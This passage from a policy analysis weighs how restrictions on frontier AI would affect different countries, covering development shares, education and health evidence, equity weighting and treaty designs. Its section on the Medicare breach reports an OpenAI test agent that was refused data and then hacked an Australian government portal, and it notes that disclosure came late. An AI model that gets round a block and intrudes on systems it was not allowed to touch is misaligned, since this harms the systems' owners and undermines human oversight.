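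## How would the costs and benefits fall across countries?

If the United States and China restricted frontier AI, their decision would also affect the nearly four in five people who live elsewhere. Whether it would be good for those people depends on which countries create the risk of catastrophe (here meaning mass death), which are exposed to it, which would lose income if development slowed, and which would lose the services that better AI would have brought.

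### Who creates the hazard

Most frontier development takes place in the United States, with China a distant second. The table's figures on models and large clusters come from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and its chip figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records.

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
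|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Computing power of the 500 largest known clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI computing power installed since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

The earlier figures of 50 and 30 match Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). They are probably lower because the report's data stop in February and researchers keep adding models to the list. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 models in that count. A model can qualify as "notable" by being widely cited, which is a looser standard than "frontier", so the 13 models from other countries don't mean that 13 more developers are near the frontier.

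American companies run data centres abroad, so a chip's location doesn't show who controls it. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's computing power by Epoch AI's median estimate. Including them would raise China's share to between 7% and 8%.

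Investment is even more lopsided. The Next Web (2026) reports that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures exaggerate the gap because they leave out Chinese state funding. The UN trade and development body UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) cites an estimate of $210 billion in state-backed support over a decade. If a tenth of that came on top of private investment in 2025, the ratio would fall to about 9 to 1.

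A few other places could slow everyone down without building frontier models themselves. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, and ASML in Europe has at least 80% of the market for the machines that print them.

### Who is exposed

An engineered pandemic would spread beyond the country where it began. If it killed people at the same rate everywhere, nearly four-fifths of the deaths would be outside the United States and China.

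Exposure to smaller harms depends more on local defences. The United Nations panel considers poorer countries disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because they have less capacity to limit the damage. Models also give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data, and safeguards may not fit local habits. A filter designed to catch American bank fraud could miss a scam that uses mobile money in East Africa.

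Poverty also offers a little protection from AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July that a third of humanity is still offline (Karim, 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*). A chatbot can't easily defraud someone who has no internet connection, but AI may still disrupt her bank or hospital, and a pandemic could reach her before a vaccine did.

Few of the exposed countries have much say in how AI is governed. UNCTAD found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, took part in none of seven major international AI governance initiatives.

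### The Medicare breach

Rich countries that don't build frontier AI are also exposed to its risks. In June 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent had to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

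Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent had found a way to run instructions on the server through its public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

The breach did little damage. The portal holds aggregate figures rather than the medical histories of Australia's 27 million people, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. But the breach may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site had blocked the agent, which "didn't accept no for an answer".

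OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but told nobody in Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the last month's delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

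Australia has an AI safety institute and a round-the-clock cyber security centre, and its own systems still failed to detect the intrusion. A country with neither would probably do worse. An Australian law against selling unsafe models would not have helped, because OpenAI was using the agent inside the company. An American rule on internal use, like the one Amodei proposes, might have helped. So countries that build no frontier AI can benefit from a restriction that only a foreign government can impose. The breach is much better evidence of exposure to accidents, and to late warnings about them, than of exposure to catastrophe.

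### Who would lose income

American companies and their investors would lose the most. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI.

Companies that supply the hardware would also lose, and most of them are in Asia. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites an estimate by the trade insurer Allianz Trade that exports of AI-related goods were worth $3.8 trillion in 2025, or 15% of world trade. Asia supplied 65% of them. China had the largest share (18%), followed by Taiwan (12%) and Hong Kong (11%), and Malaysia was among the ten largest exporters. The category includes semiconductors and network equipment with many other uses, so frontier development accounts for only part of this trade.

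The choice of restriction matters to these exporters. A cap on the share of computing power used for capability research would let companies keep buying chips to serve customers, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would probably remove much of the demand for chips.

Most poor countries have less income at stake. Guterres said that many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of the money going into AI. Some would lose work such as content moderation, or sales of the minerals used in hardware. But slower development could protect other incomes. UNCTAD warns that AI may undercut the low-cost labour that poorer countries sell to richer ones. Nobody has reliably estimated the net effect, and a slowdown might leave some poor countries with more income than they would otherwise have had.

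### Would poor countries lose the most useful services?

A restriction might hurt poor countries most, because a village without a doctor has more to gain from AI that gives good medical advice than a city with thousands of doctors. But poor countries might lose little if existing models stayed available and most of the gains from new ones would have gone to the rich.

Some of the best evidence comes from a trial in Sierra Leone, where there are too few qualified teachers and fewer than two-thirds of pupils finish junior secondary school. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the trial, which enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini model in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the topic, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what it had learned.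 Gemini mostly asked guiding questions and rarely gave the answer.

Scores in the Gemini classes rose by an extra 0.258 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores are), enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The researchers equate this to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of normal progress in poorer countries. The figure in years is large partly because pupils there normally progress slowly, by around 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year.

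The result is encouraging but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027, which is almost zero, to 0.488. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm set and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, lists only 1,423 pupils in the balanced panel, so about a fifth of those enrolled had dropped out of it. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of giving pupils tablets and computers.

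Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The researchers estimate that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

All these gains came from existing models, which a pause beginning today would not take away. The classes used Gemini 2.5 Pro for most of the trial and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks, both now at least a year old. The researchers also doubt that stronger models alone would help the weaker pupils. They say this help "will not come for free from improving AI capabilities", and they expect reading, motivation and familiarity with computers to matter more.

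Evidence from medicine is similar. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, and has saved the sight of thousands. The United Nations panel stresses that this worked because a network of clinics was already in place to treat the people identified by the screening. Karim reports that AI that monitors fishing grounds in Kiribati has helped recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing. These are specialised tools, and most of the restrictions under discussion would not affect them.

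OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* makes a version of this argument, maintaining that most people use far less than the company's models can already do. OpenAI has a commercial interest in heavier use, but the claim fits what happened in Sierra Leone, where a day of teacher training and some shared devices were enough to get a great deal out of a model that millions of people already had.

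Future models could still add benefits. A halt in 2023, for example, would have prevented Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial can't show whether the newer Gemini taught better than the older one, because every class switched at the same time. Better models may also make fewer mistakes, which matters most where no doctor or teacher is available to catch them.

A pause would also delay models that could help scientists make discoveries. A model that helped them find a malaria vaccine could be worth more to poor countries than any AI tutor. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has already sped up work on vaccines and drug resistance. Nobody has measured how many such discoveries stronger general-purpose models would bring, or how many would concern diseases that mainly affect poor people. The possible loss is small for a one-year delay but could be very large for a prohibition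 lasting decades.

Existing models may not stay available on good terms either. Google updated the model partway through the trial, on 18 November 2025, and a company that can replace a model can also withdraw it, unless people have already downloaded its weights. A restriction on releasing weights could therefore hurt poor countries more than a limit on frontier research, although downloadable models are also easier to misuse because people can remove their safeguards.

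Under most proposals, developers should still be able to adapt existing models to local languages. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each fragment of text. Training an existing model with 70 billion parameters on another 10 billion fragments would therefore take about 4 × 10²¹ calculations (FLOP), far below the 10²³ that the draft treaty would allow for further training. The treaty's ban on some AI research could do more harm, because better algorithms also make AI cheaper to run. By contrast, a rule that moved computing power from research to serving customers might lower prices.

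Economic models support the claim that most gains from AI would go outside low-income countries. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimate that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it. *L'IA et les divergences mondiales de productivité* likewise concludes that structural weaknesses in poorer countries could outweigh advantages such as a young workforce. Where a lack of electricity, devices or internet connections limits AI use, a year's delay in frontier development may not delay the arrival of useful AI at all.

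A short slowdown aimed at new frontier models would probably take away few of the benefits that AI has been shown to bring poor countries. This conclusion is less well supported for a long prohibition, and it doesn't hold for a restriction that makes existing models scarcer or more expensive.

### What is a poorer person's safety worth?

Weighing these losses against a lower risk of catastrophe is harder across countries because the value of a statistical life depends on income. In Jones's example, an American whose life is valued at $10 million would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of dying. People in a country with a tenth of US income, about $8,500 a year, couldn't afford that much. If willingness to pay falls in proportion to income, they would pay $10,000, which implies a value of a statistical life of $1 million. Both groups would give up a little over a year's income, so by that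 measure they care about survival equally.

The value of a life is only approximately proportional to consumption. In Jones's formula from *The A.I. Dilemma*, a year of American life is worth six times annual consumption. When γ is 1, the multiple at a tenth of American consumption is 6 + ln(0.1), or 3.7, which makes a life worth about $620,000. When γ is 2, the multiple is 7 × 0.1 − 1, or −0.3. Taken literally, a person with a tenth of American consumption would be better off dead. This absurd result is a reason not to apply a formula fitted to Americans to people who are much poorer.

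A moral problem arises when analysts add up money values across countries. Suppose they value a life at $10 million in the United States and $1 million in a poorer country, and two safety measures cost the same. One would prevent 1,000 deaths in the United States, a benefit of $10 billion, and the other would prevent 5,000 deaths in the poorer country, a benefit of $5 billion. A cost-benefit analysis would favour the measure that saves fewer people. Climate economists faced angry protests in the 1990s over studies that valued lives in this way.

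The standard correction is equity weighting. Since an extra dollar does more for a poor person, the analyst multiplies each person's gains and losses by

(reference income / own income)^γ

With American income as the reference and γ at 1, a dollar in the poorer country counts ten times as much as an American dollar. A life there is then worth 10 × $1 million, the same as an American life. This equality depends on γ being 1 and on willingness to pay being proportional to income. With γ at 2, a dollar there would count a hundred times as much as an American dollar, and a life there would count as much as ten American lives.

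Valuing every life at $10 million and leaving everything else in unweighted dollars would be a simpler correction, but it could force poor people to pay more for safety than they would choose to. A measure that removed a 1% risk of death and cost each of them $50,000, almost six years' income, would pass the test because its benefit would be valued at $100,000. Equity weighting avoids this by weighting the costs as well. The weights cancel out when the same people pay and benefit, so they can change the result only when a measure affects rich and poor people differently.

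These weights also reduce the rich country's share of the gains. Suppose AI raises American incomes by 4% and incomes in the poorer country by 2%, roughly the ratio that Cerutti and colleagues estimate. Each American then gains $3,400 and each person in the poorer country gains $170. If the populations are equal, Americans get 95% of the gain in dollars but two-thirds after weighting.

Equity weighting can count for or against a restriction. In the table below, the restriction lowers everyone's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $10,000 to an American and $1,000 to someone in the poorer country. The costs are invented, the two countries have equal populations and γ is 1.

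| | Poorer country loses a lot | Poorer country loses little |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to each American | $6,000 | $11,500 |
| Cost to each person in the poorer country | $2,000 | $100 |
| Net benefit in plain dollars | $3,000 | −$600 |
| Net benefit after weighting | −$6,000 | $7,500 |

If the poorer country loses a lot of useful services, giving more weight to poorer people's gains and losses turns a good policy into a bad one. If it loses little, the weighting turns a bad policy into a good one, because poor people gain protection at little loss to themselves, and that benefit now outweighs the cost to Americans. Evidence from existing models suggests that a short slowdown would be closer to the second case. A prohibition that delayed a malaria vaccine for decades could fall under the first.

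The two cases also differ in whether a payment could leave people in both countries better off than with no restriction. When the poorer country loses little, Americans are each $1,500 worse off, and the $900 gained by each person in the poorer country is too small to compensate them. When the poorer country loses a lot, Americans are each $4,000 better off and people in the poorer country are each $1,000 worse off. If each American then paid $2,000 to someone in the poorer country, both would be better off.

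## Should states carry different duties?

A payment from a rich country to a poorer one can make an AI restriction worthwhile for both, but governments would have to agree on who owes it and whether poorer countries should also get easier rules. Climate negotiators relied on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. How well it works for AI depends on the type of harm. Some harms build up gradually across many countries, but a single careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe, which here means mass death or an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

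### Four reasons to ask more of some states

A state might owe more because it contributed more to the hazard, is better able to act, gained more from the technology, or already has a well-off population.

If duties depend on contribution to the risk, the United States has the heaviest, followed by China. Past contributions matter less for AI than for climate change, where carbon dioxide emitted a century ago is still warming the planet. A model that a company retired in 2023 no longer endangers anyone, although later models still use its methods. Responsibility for AI risk therefore depends mainly on what developers are doing now, and a state could end most of its contribution by stopping development. Contributors to AI risk have less of an excuse in one respect, because the heads of leading AI companies have warned of catastrophe while building the technology, whereas rich countries burned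 coal for generations before anyone understood the consequences.

If duties depend on capacity, more countries have them. Norway has no frontier developer but could easily help to pay for inspectors. The Netherlands could slow every developer by withholding chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could do so by withholding chips. Many poorer countries struggle to enforce AI rules even at home. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) gives countries in the Global South (roughly, the developing world) an average score of 27 for responsible AI governance, against 55 in the Global North. It found evidence that existing frameworks were being put into practice in 45% of cases in the South and 66% in the North. International lawyers use the term "capability approach" for tying a state's duties to what it can do. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) cites the Kyoto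 Protocol on climate change as a major example.

The argument from benefit is usually that states that profit from AI should carry more of the duty. These again include the United States, but also the Asian exporters that sell it hardware. One could also argue that everyone should share the burden, because everyone would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe.

Need for development is the best argument for leniency in climate policy, because a poor country that couldn't burn fuel might have to go without electricity. The argument is weaker for frontier AI, because poor countries need cheap, reliable AI, and hardly any of them needs to train a frontier model. The pupils in Sierra Leone who learned more mathematics with Gemini, for example, used a model that Google had trained. Poor countries' need is therefore a good reason to give them money, equipment and access, but not to let them build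 the most dangerous systems. One objection is that a country that only buys AI depends on its suppliers' goodwill.

The choice of ground makes a large difference to the bill. Suppose an international agency for AI safety needs $1 billion a year.

| Basis for sharing the cost | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution (computing power in the largest clusters) | $750m | $150m | $100m |
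| Capacity (UN budget scale, 2025–2027) | $220m | $200m | $580m |
| Benefit from greater safety (population) | $42m | $172m | $786m |

The UN scale depends mainly on national income, with discounts for poorer countries and a cap of 22%, which the United States reaches. Dividing the cost by population would make people who had no part in creating the danger pay most of it. That is a good reason to base states' duties on their profit from AI rather than on their protection against its dangers.

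China is the hardest case because the grounds for assigning duties conflict. It is the second-largest frontier developer, but its income per person is less than a sixth of America's. It has long called itself a developing country and still does, but in September 2025 it said it would stop seeking special treatment on that basis in new World Trade Organization negotiations.

China presents itself as a donor in AI. It co-chairs a UN group with Zambia on building AI capacity in developing countries, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization opened in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Global Times' *China, West need to cooperate on setting global AI governing standards*. An editorial in the same state newspaper, *Make AI governance a new ‘intersection’ for global cooperation*, warns that "regulatory gaps in any single country may become sources of global risk". A government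 that takes this view can't easily ask for an exemption from safety rules. Negotiators could also avoid the argument over labels by attaching duties to the activity, so that any company training a model above a given size would face the same rules wherever it was based.

### What earlier treaties did

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required every country that joined to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten extra years. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The substitutes cost more, so in 1990 the parties agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover the extra cost for poorer ones. China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries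 outside it, which made staying out expensive.

The Montreal Protocol worked. Every country in the United Nations joined, the world has phased out about 99% of the listed chemicals, and most of the ozone layer should recover by around 2040. There was some cheating. Emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, then fell again after scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by sampling the air, a method that can't detect a secret AI training run.

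The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, set emissions targets only for rich and formerly communist states, which had to cut emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also binding developing countries. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada later withdrew. The states that stayed met their targets, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe, but between 1990 and 2012 China's emissions roughly quadrupled and the world's rose by about half. Exempting China looked reasonable in 1997, but the protocol had no way to bring it in as it grew. An AI treaty with a fixed list of exempt countries could go out of date much faster.

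The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the two lists. Every state sets its own pledge and is supposed to strengthen it every five years. Rich states should lead and provide finance, and poorer ones have more leeway in reporting. Nearly every state joined, although the United States has left twice. Before the agreement, the UN projected 3–3.5°C of warming this century. It now projects 2.3–2.5°C if states carry out their pledges in full. That is still above the agreed limit of "well below" 2°C, and nothing in the agreement forces states to pledge enough to meet it.

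The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, differentiates in the opposite direction. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The other parties gave up the right to build them and accepted inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, and only four countries besides the original five have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than people feared in the 1960s. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it.

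The NPT bargain has weaknesses that matter for AI. The nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century after the treaty was agreed, which other states resent. The civilian nuclear technology offered as a reward for restraint can also help a state build weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers still agreed to trade with India, giving it that reward without requiring it to join the treaty.

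These designs suit different kinds of hazard, and AI poses several.

| Design | Suits a hazard where | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same duty for all, with later deadlines and a fund (Montreal) | damage builds up slowly and poorer states mainly lack money | rules on testing AI used in hospitals or banks |
| Exemption for poorer states (Kyoto) | exempt states contribute little and will not grow quickly | few, because companies can move |
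| Pledges that states set themselves (Paris) | each state's effort helps a little | retraining workers, or limiting data centres' energy use |
| Restraint in return for access (NPT) | one failure can harm everyone | limits on training frontier models |

### What the Global South asked for in Geneva

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Some of the most direct appeals to the climate principles came from civil society. In a written submission from May, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to recognise common but differentiated responsibilities as a "ground norm" for international AI governance. It also asked them to adopt the precautionary approach as "the baseline for AI development and deployment" and require risk assessments before high-risk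 systems go into use.

The Forum is a coalition of 45 organisations from the Global South. It repeated both demands in a joint statement with the Global South Alliance, a network of 26 more organisations, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*.

They are concerned with economic dependence and harm that is already happening, rather than catastrophe. The Forum bases differentiated responsibilities on solidarity and on the need to redress "extractivism", by which it means that poorer countries supply the data, minerals and cheap labour for AI while others take the profits. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that the joint statement calls for a moratorium on systems that threaten human rights, such as remote biometric recognition, spyware and autonomous weapons. These limits apply to what people sell and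 use, so a company could respect all of them while training a superintelligence. The Forum's compulsory risk assessments might also apply to frontier models, if those counted as "high-risk".

Venturini and Meira (2026) illustrate the difference in priorities in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, where they complain that people often present the risks of AI as science fiction when harms such as gender-based violence and predictive policing are already well documented. The complaint is fair, but evidence of present harm doesn't make a future catastrophe less likely, and an engineered pandemic would kill people in poor countries too.

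In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing-country governments, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asks for a Global Fund on AI, compulsory sharing of technology and an equal voice in setting standards. The statement mentions neither catastrophe nor common but differentiated responsibilities by name. It asks for "interoperability, not uniformity" in regulation, so that each country can adapt its rules to local conditions. Local adaptation makes sense for AI in schools or courts, but a single worldwide limit on frontier training could not allow it.

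Chinese writing on the subject is closer to the safety debate. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026), two scholars at Fudan University, recommend that countries with little capacity adopt AI rules in phases, with international funding. Their proposal would not lighten China's duties, because they treat China as a major power beside the United States and the European Union and leave it out of their four types of Global South country.

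The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) discusses threats to human survival and calls for a "differentiated responsibility-sharing mechanism", citing the UNFCCC as a precedent. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work for this China-based organisation, with contributors from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. Leading developers would have to assess the risks of frontier models, and the people affected would have a right to supervise them. That right would be useful to a country like Australia after the Medicare breach.

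The Geneva meeting produced no binding commitments, and the next session is due in New York in May 2027. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes as closing gaps between countries, building capacity, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) finds that the approach can't counter American and Chinese dominance but could help other countries strengthen their position together.

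The Forum's argument is a problem for anyone who wants to win poorer countries' support for a restriction by offering them AI infrastructure. If rich countries owe them that infrastructure as redress for past exploitation, they owe it whether or not AI is dangerous. A treaty based on this exchange would require poorer countries to accept a restriction to get something they believe they are already owed.

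### If one developer is enough

The main objection to differentiated duties is that an exemption could defeat the whole rule. A country with only 1% of the world's developers might still produce the system that escapes, whereas a country with a similarly small share of emissions can add only a little to global warming. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) says AI regimes in general may need to be global because bad actors can move or hide their location. The World Internet Conference calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest plank allows.

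The strength of the objection depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose ten countries each have one frontier project, and each project has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps through carelessness. Together they create about a 40% chance of catastrophe. A treaty that stops nine and exempts one cuts this to 5%, so it is still well worth having. Now suppose instead that there is a 40% chance that nobody can control a frontier system, however careful they are. Stopping nine projects then leaves the risk at 40%, because the tenth is enough to cause the catastrophe. People who want a prohibition mostly fear something like the second case, so they have the strongest reason to reject exemptions.

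Even in the first case, the nine other companies might move to the exempt country. An AI treaty that borrowed the climate treaty's lists would make this easy, because those lists leave wealthy countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and South Korea out of the developed group.

States can avoid the problem by applying the same limit on dangerous development everywhere and varying the other duties. Rich countries and frontier developers could pay most of the cost, and inspectors could spend most of their time where most of the computing power is. Poorer countries could have longer to set up a regulator or submit their first reports, but not to comply with the limit itself. The Montreal Protocol's ten extra years were tolerable because a few more years of CFCs did limited damage, while a single training run during a grace period might be fatal.

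States could also receive different access to benefits, with the most help going to those that have the least AI of their own. This need not cost much. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has a budget of $965 million for 2024–2026. The same amount would buy about 1,900 sets of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at their 2025 price, or some 35 sets for each country in Africa, before paying for electricity and staff. The budget averages $322 million a year, about 0.06% of the largest cloud companies' expected investment in 2026, according to industry estimates.

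Deciding what to share is harder than deciding how much. Rich countries could guarantee others the use of advanced models over the internet but keep the model weights at home, where they can maintain safeguards and watch for misuse. That would reduce the risk of repeating what happened with the Canadian reactor. But a supplier can cut off a service at any time, and the Global Digital Justice Forum wants "technological autonomy". Its proposed "CERN for AI", a network of publicly funded research centres named after the European physics laboratory, would be compatible with a restriction if the centres stayed below the common limit, but would add another frontier developer if they trained frontier models.

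### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* applies the same training limits and deadlines to every party. Each would have 120 days to register its large chip clusters and move them into facilities open to monitoring. This would be a far bigger task in the United States than in most of Africa, so equal deadlines need not be unfair to poor countries. Poor countries would find it harder to set up a national agency to police AI research, which the draft also requires.

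States would fund the agency on a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling. This scale divides costs by ability to pay rather than by contribution to the problem, so the United States and China would pay similar amounts even though the United States has five times as much computing power in large clusters. Dividing costs by contribution would be fairer here, because most of the agency's work would be monitoring American data centres.

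The rule on surprise inspections also favours countries with many sites. Inspectors could carry out at most 20 a year in any one country unless the agency's council changed the limit. Cai and Guan cite a count of 4,438 data centres in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa. Many of these have nothing to do with AI, and the agency would monitor declared clusters continuously, but a hidden project would be less likely to receive a surprise inspection in the United States than in a small country. A limit that rose with the number of sites would treat countries more equally.

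Smaller countries would have a good deal of power. Each party would have one vote in the conference that oversees the budget. A council of 15 would take most decisions. Five seats would be reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten would be elected and spread across regions. No member would have a veto, so the ten elected members could approve an exemption from the training limits, which needs a two-thirds vote, even if the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all opposed it. Poorer countries might welcome this, but the United States and China would probably refuse to give others that much control over limits that their own safety depended on.

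Parties to the treaty would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside it, and would need the agency's authorisation to sell them other advanced chips, including those in ordinary smartphones. As a last resort, a party could use sabotage or military force to stop dangerous AI development by a country outside the treaty or by another party. The treaty would allow every party to take these "Protective Actions", but only a few have the means to carry out a strike abroad.

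For a poor country with no AI industry, the main reason to join would thus be to avoid punishment. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with non-members, but it paid members' extra costs. Under the draft, voluntary contributions would fund help with beneficial uses of AI. Members could buy chips more easily and would have a vote, but they would have no right to use models trained by others.

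Equal limits would preserve an unequal starting position. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but American and Chinese companies already own models trained with far more. Everyone else would have to stop well short of those models. The NPT gave the five nuclear powers a similar advantage, but it at least gave its other parties a right to civilian nuclear technology. The draft could similarly guarantee poorer members supervised use of existing models, with little loss of safety.

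### An "AI Paris Agreement" or a framework convention

Some proposals start from climate diplomacy instead. In Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, the former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio argues for commitments that states review and strengthen regularly, with developing countries fully involved. Self-set pledges alone would work badly for frontier development, because the state with the most to gain from racing would decide for itself how much to hold back. Palacio therefore adds independent testing, compulsory incident reports and verification like that used for nuclear weapons. Most of her rules would be stricter for more dangerous systems, and strictest for frontier models.

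The Paris Agreement would also be too slow a model, because states revise their pledges every five years. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 390 times larger by the first revision.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The UNFCCC is one, and the Kyoto Protocol was made under it. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this may be the most tractable route for AI, because the alternative could be two rival regimes. The United States and its allies might agree on safety rules that protect their lead, while a group of excluded countries, perhaps led by China, agreed to share benefits and strictly limit risk. A broad convention could include something for both groups. It could also let states wait for better evidence before fixing details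 that would be hard to change later.

Waiting is also a framework convention's greatest weakness. Kyoto took effect 11 years after the UNFCCC, and Paris 22 years after it. Delay is not inevitable, since the Montreal Protocol took effect within four months of its parent convention. But Villalobos and Maas point out that states often choose a framework because they can't agree on anything more specific.

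They therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention would contain precise prohibitions where states already agree, with verification from the start, and would list the protocols that states had to negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. It could also make access to markets and some benefits of AI conditional on compliance, much as the NPT does with nuclear technology. This would allow a uniform limit on dangerous development and duties that vary by state for everything else, but it assumes that states can agree on the prohibitions.

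Others have outlined similar designs. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single framework, with annexes, that would combine a common system for evaluating frontier models with fairer access. Ullah and Sohail (2025), writing from Pakistan, argue in *Regulating AI Across Borders* for a binding treaty with tiered obligations.

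A framework convention has another drawback where rivals are racing. Villalobos and Maas explain that its duties normally bind each state whatever the others do. That works for contributions to a fund, because one country's failure to pay is no reason for another to stop, but not for a pause, where the United States and China would each want to be bound only if the other complied. The two would probably need a separate agreement for that, and a convention could then extend the limits to everyone else.

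Countries that had no part in drafting those limits might refuse to accept them. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime was open to non-members, but India has never signed it and Brazil did not join until 2022, partly because neither had helped to negotiate it.

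## Does the law already oblige states to act?

No treaty limits the training of frontier AI. The Council of Europe adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024, but on bans it only requires each party to assess whether some uses of AI call for one. Any legal duty states already have to restrict frontier development must therefore come from rules they accepted for other purposes. Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that such a duty exists. Their concern is human extinction, and "catastrophe" here means that.

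Much of their case rests on unwritten law. Customary international law consists of what states generally do because they believe the law requires it, and it binds even states that have signed nothing. The argument has five steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, because many treaties contain it and states widely practise it.
2. It reaches beyond the environment. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology apply it to human health, and the Rio Declaration was itself meant to protect people.
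3. It imposes a duty. A state that ignores plausible signs of danger fails to show due diligence, the level of care that the law expects of a government.
4. The duty doesn't depend on a cost-benefit test, because the 1992 texts ask only for "cost-effective" measures.
5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create, and human rights bodies have begun to interpret this right in a precautionary way.

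They conclude that states must regulate the risk of extinction from AI now, but leave open what form the regulation should take.

### Is precaution a general rule?

In *Biotech Products*, a World Trade Organization case, the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's slow approval of genetically modified crops. The Europeans argued that precaution had become a general principle of international law. In 2006 the panel hearing the case answered that lawyers were still debating this and that no international court had authoritatively recognised such a principle. According to Our World Is Not for Sale, a network that campaigns on trade, the panel declined to settle the question because it could decide the case without doing so. The panel did not reject the principle, but anyone who claims that precaution is a customary rule has to prove it.

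The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) has since been more favourable to precaution. Its seabed chamber advised on the duties of states that sponsor companies to mine the ocean floor in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The chamber said that the Rio wording was non-binding but that the mining regulations had turned it into an obligation. It added that the spread of precaution through treaties had "initiated a trend" towards making it customary law.

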